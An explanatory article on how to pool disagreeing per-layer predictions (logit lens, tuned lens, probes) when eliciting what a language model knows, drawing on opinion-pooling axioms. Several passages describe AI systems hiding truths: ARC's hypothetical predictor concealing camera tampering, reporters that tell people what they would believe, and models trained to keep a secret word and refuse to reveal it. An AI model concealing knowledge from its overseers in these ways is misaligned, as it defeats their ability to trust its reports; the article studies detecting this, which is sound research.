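# How to Combine Disagreeing Layer Predictions When Eliciting What a Language Model Knows

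## What layer predictions are and why they can conflict

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and predict the next token from the last layer's output. Researchers can also compute a prediction from the model's internal state at an earlier layer. Doing this at every layer gives a series of predictions for a single question. These usually move gradually towards the final output. Sometimes, though, the middle layers predict a different answer from the last layer, and in some of those cases the middle layers' answer is correct.

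Someone who wants to know what information the model holds then has several conflicting numbers and needs a single one. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called opinion pooling, in which the numbers come from human experts who disagree, and have worked out in some detail the properties of different combining rules. Applying those results to layers takes some argument, because a layer is not an expert.

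### How a transformer builds its answer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer takes in this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. If hₖ stands for the residual stream on its way into layer k, and Fₖ for what that layer computes, then

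hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading in a piece of information and writing out its negative. The right answer can therefore be present at a middle layer even though the model outputs a different one, because later layers either cancel the right answer or add more weight to another.

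### Three ways to read a layer

A layer readout is a probability or score for an answer, computed from the activations of one layer. Activations are the numbers in the model's state at that depth. Three methods of computing a readout are common, and they measure slightly different things.

The simplest method is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) tried on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's output map directly to an intermediate layer, which amounts to setting all the later updates in the equation above to zero. This assumes that the intermediate layer already uses the format the output map expects, which is not guaranteed. A network could rotate its vector at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens would then return gibberish. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this: a layer that only adds to the stream tends to keep the same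 coordinates, and a training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the final answer was often among the top few candidates by the middle of the network.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top guess was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Even where the guesses look sensible, the lens favours some tokens more than the final output does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was four to five bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the lens can also miss information that later layers rely on,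 because that information may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to improve on the logit lens. For each layer, they learn a matrix and an offset that translate the layer's state into last-layer format, then apply the usual output map. They fit the translation on a large body of text so that its predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. These predictions are far less biased than the logit lens's and much closer to the final distribution. However, fitting to the final output is a drawback when looking for truths that the output leaves out, because where the model ends up wrong, it pulls the inner layers' predictions towards the wrong answer too. Belrose and colleagues defend this target on the ground that it does not reward the lens for learning things the model itself has not learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)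 warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the translation may hide intermediate steps of the computation. They also describe a newer Jacobian lens, which estimates how a layer's state influences the model's later outputs, on average over many prompts. It works best in the middle of the network and is noisy near the bottom.

The third method uses a probe instead of the model's vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict a label, such as true or false. In the simplest case, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Relying on a probe means assuming that the labels are right, that the training statements resemble the ones of interest, and that the probe has learned to detect truth rather than something that correlated with truth in the training set. High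 accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues add that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

The two lenses therefore estimate what the model is on course to output, while a probe estimates whatever its labels describe. If a probe at layer 15 disagrees with the final output, the layers may disagree, or the probe may be estimating something other than the model's output.

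### Latent knowledge, and why the output may not express it

Here, latent knowledge means only information about the truth that is present in a model's activations, whether or not the model's output expresses it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem of extracting this information its name and its standard illustration.

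"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the system forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be in place after a thief has taken it. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere, but its output shows only the diamond in place.

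The obvious remedy is to train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions about the scene, using cases simple enough for people to know the answers, but two quite different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal state into plain answers, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They give the same answers on the training cases but different answers when the footage fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The same worry applies to probes, since a probe trained on human labels is a small reporter.

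A later paper with the same short title, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), describes the aim as finding patterns in activations that robustly point to the truth. Even ordinary training can make a model's answers unreliable. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) observe that a model trained to imitate people may learn to repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn errors the raters cannot catch. Researchers can also deliberately finetune a model to answer falsely. Burns, Ye and colleagues tested a mild way of inducing false answers by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of their models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy in its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. A probe on its activations scored 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8%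 with them. They had trained the probe without labels, by requiring it to give the "yes" and "no" versions of a question confident probabilities that add up to one.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent demonstration, using a single inner layer. The researchers trained twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word and never says it, even when the player guesses right. The training text never contains the word either, so the model has to infer it. With the logit lens, the researchers saw the secret word's probability rise in the middle-to-late layers while the model wrote its hints. They averaged the probabilities at layer 32 over the whole response and excluded the words the model had used. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among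 the top five remaining candidates in at least one of ten responses. It came first for 35%. A second language model that saw only the hints did better, naming the word for 95% of the models, so the hints alone were usually enough to identify it. Still, the experiment shows that a word can be strongly predicted at an inner layer and absent from the output.

In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) asked similar models for the secret outright. The models mostly refused, and the inner readouts then largely failed to find the secret word. This is probably because a model can refuse without calling up the word, which leaves nothing to find at layer 32. The researchers also report that in an earlier draft, leaving unrelated conversations out of the training data made such readouts unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.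 The first study describes training on game conversations only, so its percentages may also be too high.

Layers can also conflict when no secrecy is involved. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models of two to nine billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The true counts were spread evenly over one, two and three, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes on the activations at the end of the word recovered the count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including on questions the model got wrong. The logit lens showed the last layers shifting probability away from the correct count and towards a stock answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer raised the stock answer's probability by about 30% on average. The probes did worse at the position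 from which the model predicts its answer, so some of the information never fully reaches that position. The logit-lens averages also come from roughly a hundred questions that the model had answered wrongly, which is bound to make the last layers look worse than they are overall.

A late reversal does not always mean the model has suppressed a truth. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a model that has been instructed not to use a certain word. When the model obeys, the logit lens shows the forbidden word's probability rising until about layer 25 of 28 and then dropping. For the words that the context called for most strongly, the final probability was 0.93 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. The last layers correctly lowered that word's probability, so anyone who took layer 25's prediction as the model's answer would have been wrong.

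### Log-odds, calibration and AUROC

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so its log-odds is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and 0.2 has about −1.39, so the log-odds of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel when added. Near certainty, a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the probability and about 2.3 to the log-odds. Layer readouts often provide log-odds directly. The difference between two competing tokens' logits is the log-odds of one against the other, and a logistic probe's raw score is the log-odds before the sigmoid function converts it to a probability. *HalluTracer* (2026), a detector of false answers, relies on this when it fits a probe at every layer and averages the scores.

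Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a readout gives 0.8 to each of a hundred statements, it is calibrated at that level if eighty are true and overconfident if only fifty are. There is no particular reason to expect the logit lens to be calibrated, because the model was not trained to produce intermediate states that suit the output map. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) mentions this problem, which is worst in early layers, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

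AUROC measures how well a score sorts true statements from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores changes every probability but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same. A layer can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still produce probabilities that shouldn't be averaged at face value with another layer's.

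### Five readouts that disagree

Take one statement and five readouts of the same kind, from an early layer to the last. They put the probability that the statement is true at

0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.20.

In log-odds these are roughly 0.20, 0.85, 1.39, 1.73 and −1.39. The first four rise steadily, but the last is negative, so it favors the opposite answer. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the last layer overrode a correct answer, as in the letter-counting experiments, or corrected a mistake that had built up in the earlier layers.

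One candidate answer is 0.20, the last layer's prediction. The model's output comes from this prediction alone, and the last layer builds on all the computation before it.

Another option is to trust the layer with the best record on statements whose truth is known. If that is the fourth layer, the answer is 0.85. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, gives some support for using an earlier layer, reporting that signs of a false answer are stronger in intermediate layers than in the final one. But Wang also says that principled ways to choose the layer automatically are still lacking, and proposes one based on the geometry of the activations.

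One could also use all five layers' predictions. Their average is 0.62, which weakly favors yes. Multiplying their odds gives about sixteen to one, or a probability of 0.94, but this treats the layers as independent evidence and assumes the statement was equally likely to be true or false at the start.

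## Whether layers can be treated as experts

Layers are successive stages of one computation on one prompt, so they don't provide separate evidence the way five doctors would if each had run a different test. Whether pooling their predictions makes sense depends on what a later layer has that an earlier one lacks, and on why the predictions differ.

### The data-processing argument

An argument from information theory suggests that a later layer can never hold evidence that an earlier one lacked. It has three premises:

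1. The activations of each layer, taken at all token positions together, are a fixed function of the previous layer's activations.
2. Nothing else enters on the way. The model receives no new text between layers and draws no random numbers.
3. Applying a function to some data cannot increase the information that the data carry about anything else.

If all three hold, layer 20 carries no more information than layer 10 about whether a statement is true, and neither carries more than the prompt.

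The first premise follows from the architecture. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) divides a layer into attention, which copies information between token positions, followed by a small feed-forward network. Both take only the residual stream as input.

The third premise is a theorem, the data-processing inequality: I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X). The mutual information I(T; X) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about T. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies the inequality at every layer of a simpler kind of network and concludes that relevant information can only shrink with depth.

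Every layer of a transformer probably carries the same amount of information about the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that if no two sentences ever produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations carry exactly as much information as the sentence did. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this condition holds with probability one for standard transformers that start from random weights and train in the usual way. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations.

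One objection to the second premise is that different layers store different facts in their weights, so a layer that retrieves "Canberra" when the prompt mentions the capital of Australia could be said to add information. Mutual information does not count this as an addition, because it measures what an ideal reader could infer from the activations. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they are part of the function f, and an ideal reader already knows the capital of Australia. The argument therefore rules out new evidence about the question, but it does not rule out the retrieval of stored facts, which is much of what people mean when they ask what a model knows.

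The argument also assumes that the readout uses the whole layer. Most readouts use a single token position, usually the last, and attention adds information from other positions at each layer. The state at that position in layer 20 therefore depends on more than the state at the same position in layer 19, and it can contain new information. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that, at a given position, deeper states do carry more information. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues qualifies this, because it shows that even the last position's state alone is different for every prompt. But the differences start out small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts in their test were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, although activations also grow in size with depth.

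Information from other positions seems to stop flowing in about halfway through the network. Csordás and colleagues erased the activations of individual tokens in the same model, on an arithmetic question and a two-step question, and found that erasing them in the second half hardly affected the answer. A very early readout at one position is like the opinion of someone who has read only part of a file, while the late readouts come from someone who has finished it, so there is little reason to average the two.

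### Usable information

If all the layers carry the same information, some must simply be easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. First choose a set of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. A reader's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Then

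usable information = lowest average loss without the activations − lowest average loss with them.

Suppose two answers are equally likely. A reader without access to the layer has an average log loss of one bit. If the best linear probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits, so linear probes can use 0.68 bits of the information in that layer. With no limit on the readers, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

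Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. In Xu and colleagues' example of decryption, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but people can read only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Later layers can likewise make information more usable to a probe or to the model's output map, so a later readout may still be better.

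How much of a layer's information is usable depends on the method used to decode it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) therefore takes two measurements at each layer, one for a trained linear probe and one for the model's own unembedding. The result also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, their probes found less information about parts of speech in the language model BERT than in a plain table of word vectors. The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT, and they attribute the result to limited training data.

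Usable information can also peak before the last layer. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, gave models a passage and a question, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the passage. When measured with the logit lens, usable information in the Llama models was generally higher in some intermediate layers than in the last. Taking the answer from the best layer instead of the last raised Llama2-7B's score from 54.3 to 70.8. The whole gain came from questions on which the passage did not match what the model had learned in training. Where the two agreed, using the earlier layer lowered the score from 90.9 to 86.9. The last layers therefore seem to bring in the answer the model learned in training, which hurts performance on this test but would help if the passage were wrong.

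Two more studies support Wang's finding that signs of a false answer are strongest before the last layer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on all 36 layers of a forecasting model to predict whether its forecasts would prove correct. The probes on layers 19 to 24 best distinguished correct forecasts from incorrect ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a similar peak for false answers in three models. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern outside truth detection in *Layer by Layer*, where intermediate layers gave better features than the last layer on 32 text-embedding tasks.

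A limited reader may also get more from several layers than from one. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu et al., 2025) trained a small network on the states of all layers at the last position. On a set of hard multiple-choice benchmarks, this network answered considerably better than the model itself. That supports using several layers, but the network learned how to combine them from labelled questions, so its success is weak evidence for a plain average.

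### Three accounts of why layers disagree

The right way to combine layer predictions depends on why they disagree. If the model has one estimate and every readout measures it with some error, averaging is right because the errors partly cancel. If each layer revises the previous layer's prediction, the last prediction replaces the others. If the readouts measure different quantities, their average is meaningless.

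The measurement account works best for probes trained separately to predict the same label. *HalluTracer* uses such probes, each reading the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention in a layer. It found that differences between layers help only slightly to tell true from false once the average is known. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the plain average kept at least 91.7% of the signal-to-noise ratio that fitted weights achieved, as expected if the differences were mostly noise. This test cannot detect an error that all the layers share, however, because a shared error does not affect the differences between them.

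Lens readouts fit the measurement account badly. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only 33% of the final predictions. Random error would not consistently favour the same few words, and averaging cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction. Part of the pattern may come from training the lens to match the final output, because common words are the best guess when there is little context to go on.

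These early guesses look more like drafts, since later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of them. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that logit-lens predictions start to converge on the final one around the middle of the network. At the same depth, the layers switch from mostly erasing features in the residual stream to strengthening those already there. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers' computations, but it affected the output as much as skipping an earlier one. Similarly, *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 often forms the correct next token around the middle layers, and that later layers mainly raise its probability.

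The layers are predicting the next token, however, and the best next token is not always the true answer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories that ended in a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The model had to work out the relation from a chain of two to ten others. On the ten-step stories, the logit lens found the right relation up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where the top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model. If so, the blank may have been a sensible continuation, and anyone who wanted the family relation should have read an earlier layer. In almost all the models tested, the last layers also spread probability out again after it had concentrated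 on a few relations. The researchers suggest that this may improve calibration, which would be a reason to prefer the last layer's probability even when an earlier layer ranks the answers just as well.

The different-quantities account applies most clearly in the first half of the network. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the early layers bring the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking, and the later layers choose among them. To check this without the lens, they took activations from a model classifying a text as positive or negative and inserted them while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the activations were inserted in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted in late layers. In the middle layers, the model leaned towards option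 A, and on the sentiment task "positive" stayed ahead, on average, until the last layer. A middle-layer score of 0.7 for A may therefore reflect a general preference for that letter rather than anything about the question.

Even a layer that has processed the question may represent something other than the answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reads inner layers for the "bridge" of a multi-step question, which is the intermediate answer the model needs to reach the final one. If the question asks for the capital of the country where an author was born, the bridge is the country. A readout that ranks the country highly does not conflict with a final answer that names the capital. A difference in form can also look like a difference in content. *The Latin Substrate* found romanised pieces of words in logit-lens readouts from late layers, so a low score for a word in another script may only mean that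 the layer represents it in Latin letters.

Which account holds appears to depend on the layer's depth and the readout method. Lens readouts from roughly the first half of the layers are often unrelated to the answer and are best left out. In the family stories, the lens began to show family relations about two-thirds of the way up. From there on, the readouts behave like drafts of the answer. Averaging is best justified for probes that are all trained to predict the same label, provided each one actually detects it.

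### What averaging the logit lens does

For the logit lens, the effect of averaging follows from the way the residual stream adds up. Take the last four readouts. Let s be the residual stream at the first of them, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the updates that the next three layers add. The four states are

s, s + u₁, s + u₁ + u₂, and s + u₁ + u₂ + u₃,

and their average is

s + (3/4)u₁ + (2/4)u₂ + (1/4)u₃.

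The lens applies the same output map to all four layer states. Without the normalisation step, that map is linear, so averaging the four sets of logits gives the same result as applying the map to the average state. This amounts to taking the final prediction and discounting the most recent updates. Everything the model added before the first of the four readouts counts in full, while the three later updates get weights of 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4. When the last k readouts are averaged, the i-th update among them gets a weight of 1 − i/k.

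In the example with five readouts, the last four have log-odds of 0.85, 1.39, 1.73 and −1.39, so the updates between them are about +0.54, +0.35 and −3.12. Averaging these four readouts shrinks the final layer's update from −3.12 to −0.78. The average log-odds are 0.65, which is a probability of 0.66, compared with 0.20 from the last layer alone.

Averaging helps if the late updates overshoot, either by going too far in the right direction or by moving towards a false answer. In the letter-counting experiments, for example, it would have restored some of the probability that the true count lost. If the late updates correct an earlier mistake, averaging undoes part of the correction. In the experiment with forbidden words, it would have raised the probability of a word the model was right to avoid. In many cases, the late updates only strengthen the leading answer, so averaging lowers the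 confidence without changing the answer.

Some researchers do the reverse. *Steering off Course* (2025) describes a way of generating text that compares the final layer's probabilities with those of the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from them, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. In the notation above, subtracting the first state from the last removes s and leaves u₁ + u₂ + u₃. The method is based on the hypothesis that the neurons storing facts are in the later layers. If that hypothesis is right, there is a reason not to average the late layers, because averaging gives less weight to the updates that contain the facts.

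Normalisation changes the exact weights. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream grows with depth, so rescaling shrinks the later, larger states more and gives the last updates even less weight than the fractions imply. The fractions also hold only for averages of logits or log-odds, since averages of probabilities follow no such simple formula.

The derivation fails for separately trained probes. Each layer's probe has its own set of weights. If w₀ to w₃ are the weights of four linear probes, the average score is, apart from a constant,

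¼[(w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·s + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·u₁ + (w₂ + w₃)·u₂ + w₃·u₃].

This gives the fractions above only when all four sets of weights are the same. If w₃ is much larger than the others, the last update may dominate the average even though it appears in only one readout. The last probe may also use different features from the rest, in which case the average is not a discounted version of any single prediction. *HalluTracer* fits the derivation even less well, because its probes read one attention head's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream, so no content carries over directly from one readout to the next. The readouts still depend on one another, since every head computes its output from the same stream, but they are closer to separate measurements than logit-lens readouts are.

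### Averaging one person's guesses

Two guesses by the same person also draw on the same evidence, but psychologists have found that averaging them still helps. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who guessed again after three weeks. The table gives the mean squared error for both experiments, in squared percentage points.

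| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was more accurate than either guess every time. In the replication, its error was 8% lower than the first guess's when people answered again immediately and 10% lower when they answered again after three weeks. Vul and Pashler had found a clearly larger gain over the first guess after the delay, as expected if people partly forget their first answer. The replication did not confirm this difference, with error reductions of 48 and 50, respectively. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a study of people judging whether two photographs show the same face, also found no significant benefit from waiting. In that study, combining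 two decisions by one person raised the AUROC by 5–6%, and combining decisions by different people raised it more.

Averaging two guesses can still help when they draw on the same evidence. Whether it does depends on how far apart the guesses are and how much worse one is than the other. For any two guesses, the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. In the replication without a delay, the mean of the two squared errors was 602, and the squared error of the average was 541, which is 61 lower. The second guess was only slightly worse than the first, so this reduction was enough to make the average more accurate than the first guess alone.

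Layers meet this condition less easily. An early lens readout can be so much worse than a late one that no amount of disagreement makes up for the difference. The last few readouts are closer in quality, but neighbouring layers are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Each layer starts from the total left by the previous layers, whereas a person making a second guess can start again from the question.

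## Three pooling rules and the axioms behind them

The averages and the product applied to the five readouts are instances of three general rules. Each rule combines several probability distributions over the same list of mutually exclusive answers into one. Here P₁, …, Pₙ are the readouts, P is the pooled distribution, and w₁, …, wₙ are nonnegative weights that sum to one.

### The three rules

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. It gives an answer a the probability

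P(a) = w₁P₁(a) + … + wₙPₙ(a).

With equal weights, the five readouts of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.20 average to 0.62.

The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, is the weighted geometric average:

P(a) = c · P₁(a)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(a)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the probabilities of all the answers sum to one. When there are only two answers, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. The five log-odds average 0.56, which is a probability of 0.64.

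Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that adding logits before a softmax is exactly logarithmic pooling. Averaging the logits of several logit-lens readouts therefore gives their logarithmic pool, so the earlier result that averaging discounts the latest updates applies to this rule, not to the linear pool. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship. A system that picked one of the five layers at random and used its answer would output yes with probability 0.62.

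The multiplicative pool is the product of the probabilities, adjusted for a common prior π:

P(a) = c · P₁(a) · … · Pₙ(a) / π(a)ⁿ⁻¹.

Here π(a) is the probability of a before any readouts. With an even prior, the division has no effect and the log-odds add, which gives the 0.94 found earlier.

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, while the multiplicative pool adds them and so treats every readout as new evidence. The multiplicative pool also depends heavily on the prior. If 70% of statements of this kind are true, a readout of 0.70 is no evidence, a readout of 0.55 is evidence against the statement, and the multiplicative pool drops from 0.94 to 0.35. The other two rules do not use the prior, so they stay at 0.62 and 0.64.

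### What each rule satisfies

One way to choose between the rules is to list axioms, which are requirements a good rule should meet, and check which rules meet them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses four main axioms. In these axioms, an event is any set of answers, such as "Canberra or Sydney". Updating a distribution on some information means multiplying the probability of each answer a by L(a), the probability of getting that information if a is right, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

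- Event-wise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the readouts give to that event. For every event A there is a function D_A such that P(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).
- Unanimity preservation: if all the readouts are the same distribution, the pool is that distribution too.
- External Bayesianity: updating every readout on the same information and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool once.
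- Individual-wise Bayesianity: updating just one of the readouts and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool.

Leaving aside the degenerate case in which one readout gets all the weight, the rules compare as follows.

| Axiom | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-wise independence | Yes | Only with two answers | Only with two answers |
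| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No |
| Individual-wise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes |

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that with more than two answers, linear pools are the only rules that meet the first two axioms. The idea of the proof is to take two events A and B that have no answer in common and together leave at least one answer out. Let x be the list of probabilities that the readouts give to A, and y the list for B. Since the pooled probabilities must add up,

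D_A∪B(x + y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y).

By unanimity, the pool gives an event probability zero if every readout does. Setting y to zero therefore shows that D_A∪B and D_A are the same function, and setting x to zero shows that D_A∪B and D_B are also the same. So a single function D works for all events, and D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). Since D's values stay between 0 and 1, D must be a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights total one because the pool gives probability one to the whole list of answers.

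With only two answers, A and B together cover every possibility, and the argument fails. The only remaining requirement is that the pooled probabilities of yes and no sum to one, which many rules meet, including the logarithmic pool. Most truth probes answer yes or no, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the linear pool for them. The theorem matters for lens readouts, which spread probability over a whole vocabulary.

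Even there, one needs a reason to want event-wise independence. Dietrich and List trace its appeal to the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should depend only on the members' opinions on that issue, but this idea hardly applies to layers. They also mention that nobody can change the pooled probability of one event by adding other events to the list or removing them. This practical advantage does apply to layers, because researchers who read answers off a vocabulary have to decide which tokens to list, and it would be convenient if that decision did not affect the result.

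The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian because its weights sum to one. Updating every readout on L replaces each Pᵢ by PᵢL, apart from rescaling, and the product becomes

(P₁L)^w₁ · … · (PₙL)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ · … · Pₙ^wₙ · L.

The information is counted once, as it would be if one updated the pool. Unanimity holds for the same reason. Dietrich and List add that these two axioms do not single out the logarithmic pool, because some rules whose weights change with the readouts also meet them. Further technical conditions would make it unique, but Dietrich and List do not find those conditions compelling in their own right.

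A change in the base rate is one kind of information common to all layers. Suppose someone trained the five probes on equal numbers of true and false statements, but only 30% of the new statements are true. The usual correction multiplies all odds by 3/7. The logarithmic pool gives 0.43 whether one corrects before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.46 if one corrects the readouts first and 0.41 if one corrects their average. The multiplicative pool, with its even prior left in place, gives 0.19 if one corrects the readouts first and 0.87 if one corrects the pooled result. The 0.19 is wrong because it counts the same base rate five times. Using the new prior in the formula changes it to 0.87.

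Individual-wise Bayesianity alone singles out the multiplicative rules. Dietrich and List's proof starts with every readout uniform and calls the resulting pool P₀. For any distribution P₁, updating the uniform distribution on information with L = P₁ gives P₁. When the first readout is updated this way, the axiom requires the pool to be updated on the same information, from P₀ to P₀P₁ (rescaled). Repeating the step for the other readouts gives P₀P₁ · … · Pₙ, so the rule must be multiplicative. If no readout contains anything beyond the common prior π, the pool should also be π, which requires P₀ to be proportional to 1/πⁿ⁻¹.

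Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, had already derived the same formula from Bayes' theorem. He assumes that each expert i has private evidence Eᵢ, and that the pieces of evidence are independent given the right answer. The probability of answer a, given all the evidence, is then proportional to π(a) · P(E₁|a) · … · P(Eₙ|a). Each factor P(Eᵢ|a) is proportional to Pᵢ(a)/π(a), and substituting this gives the multiplicative pool. The experts don't have to describe their evidence, because the formula uses only their priors and final opinions.

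### Shared and private information

Dietrich argues that when every member of a group thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely, what the group should believe depends on what the members know. If they all have the same information, 70% is reasonable. If each has independent information, the answer also depends on their prior. For five people with a prior of 50%, the multiplicative pool is 98.6%, because five separate pieces of evidence each raised the probability. With a prior of 80%, each piece of evidence lowered it, and the pool is 21%. Unanimity preservation is therefore a sensible requirement only when the members share their information.

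On these grounds Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, since it may represent the members' opinions fairly, but not epistemically, since it does not combine their information properly. They recommend the logarithmic pool when members have the same information but interpret it differently, and the multiplicative pool when all information is private apart from a common background. Neither is right when only some members share a piece of information, or when the private information is correlated.

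*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) distinguishes six versions of the requirement that a group revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and ordinary averaging fails all six. The versions differ in how many members receive the new information and in whether that information can be expressed as an event in the group's list.

The procedural case for the linear pool does not apply here, because there is no need to be fair to layers. Shared information is the better fit of the two epistemic cases, since all layers work from the same prompt. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to the prompt that is three times as likely to appear if the answer is yes. Ideally, the odds in each of the five readouts triple. The odds in the logarithmic pool then triple too, while those in the multiplicative pool rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The axiom that supports multiplying assumes that information can reach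 one readout without affecting the others. This hardly ever happens in a transformer, because layer 10 passes any change in its state on to the layers above.

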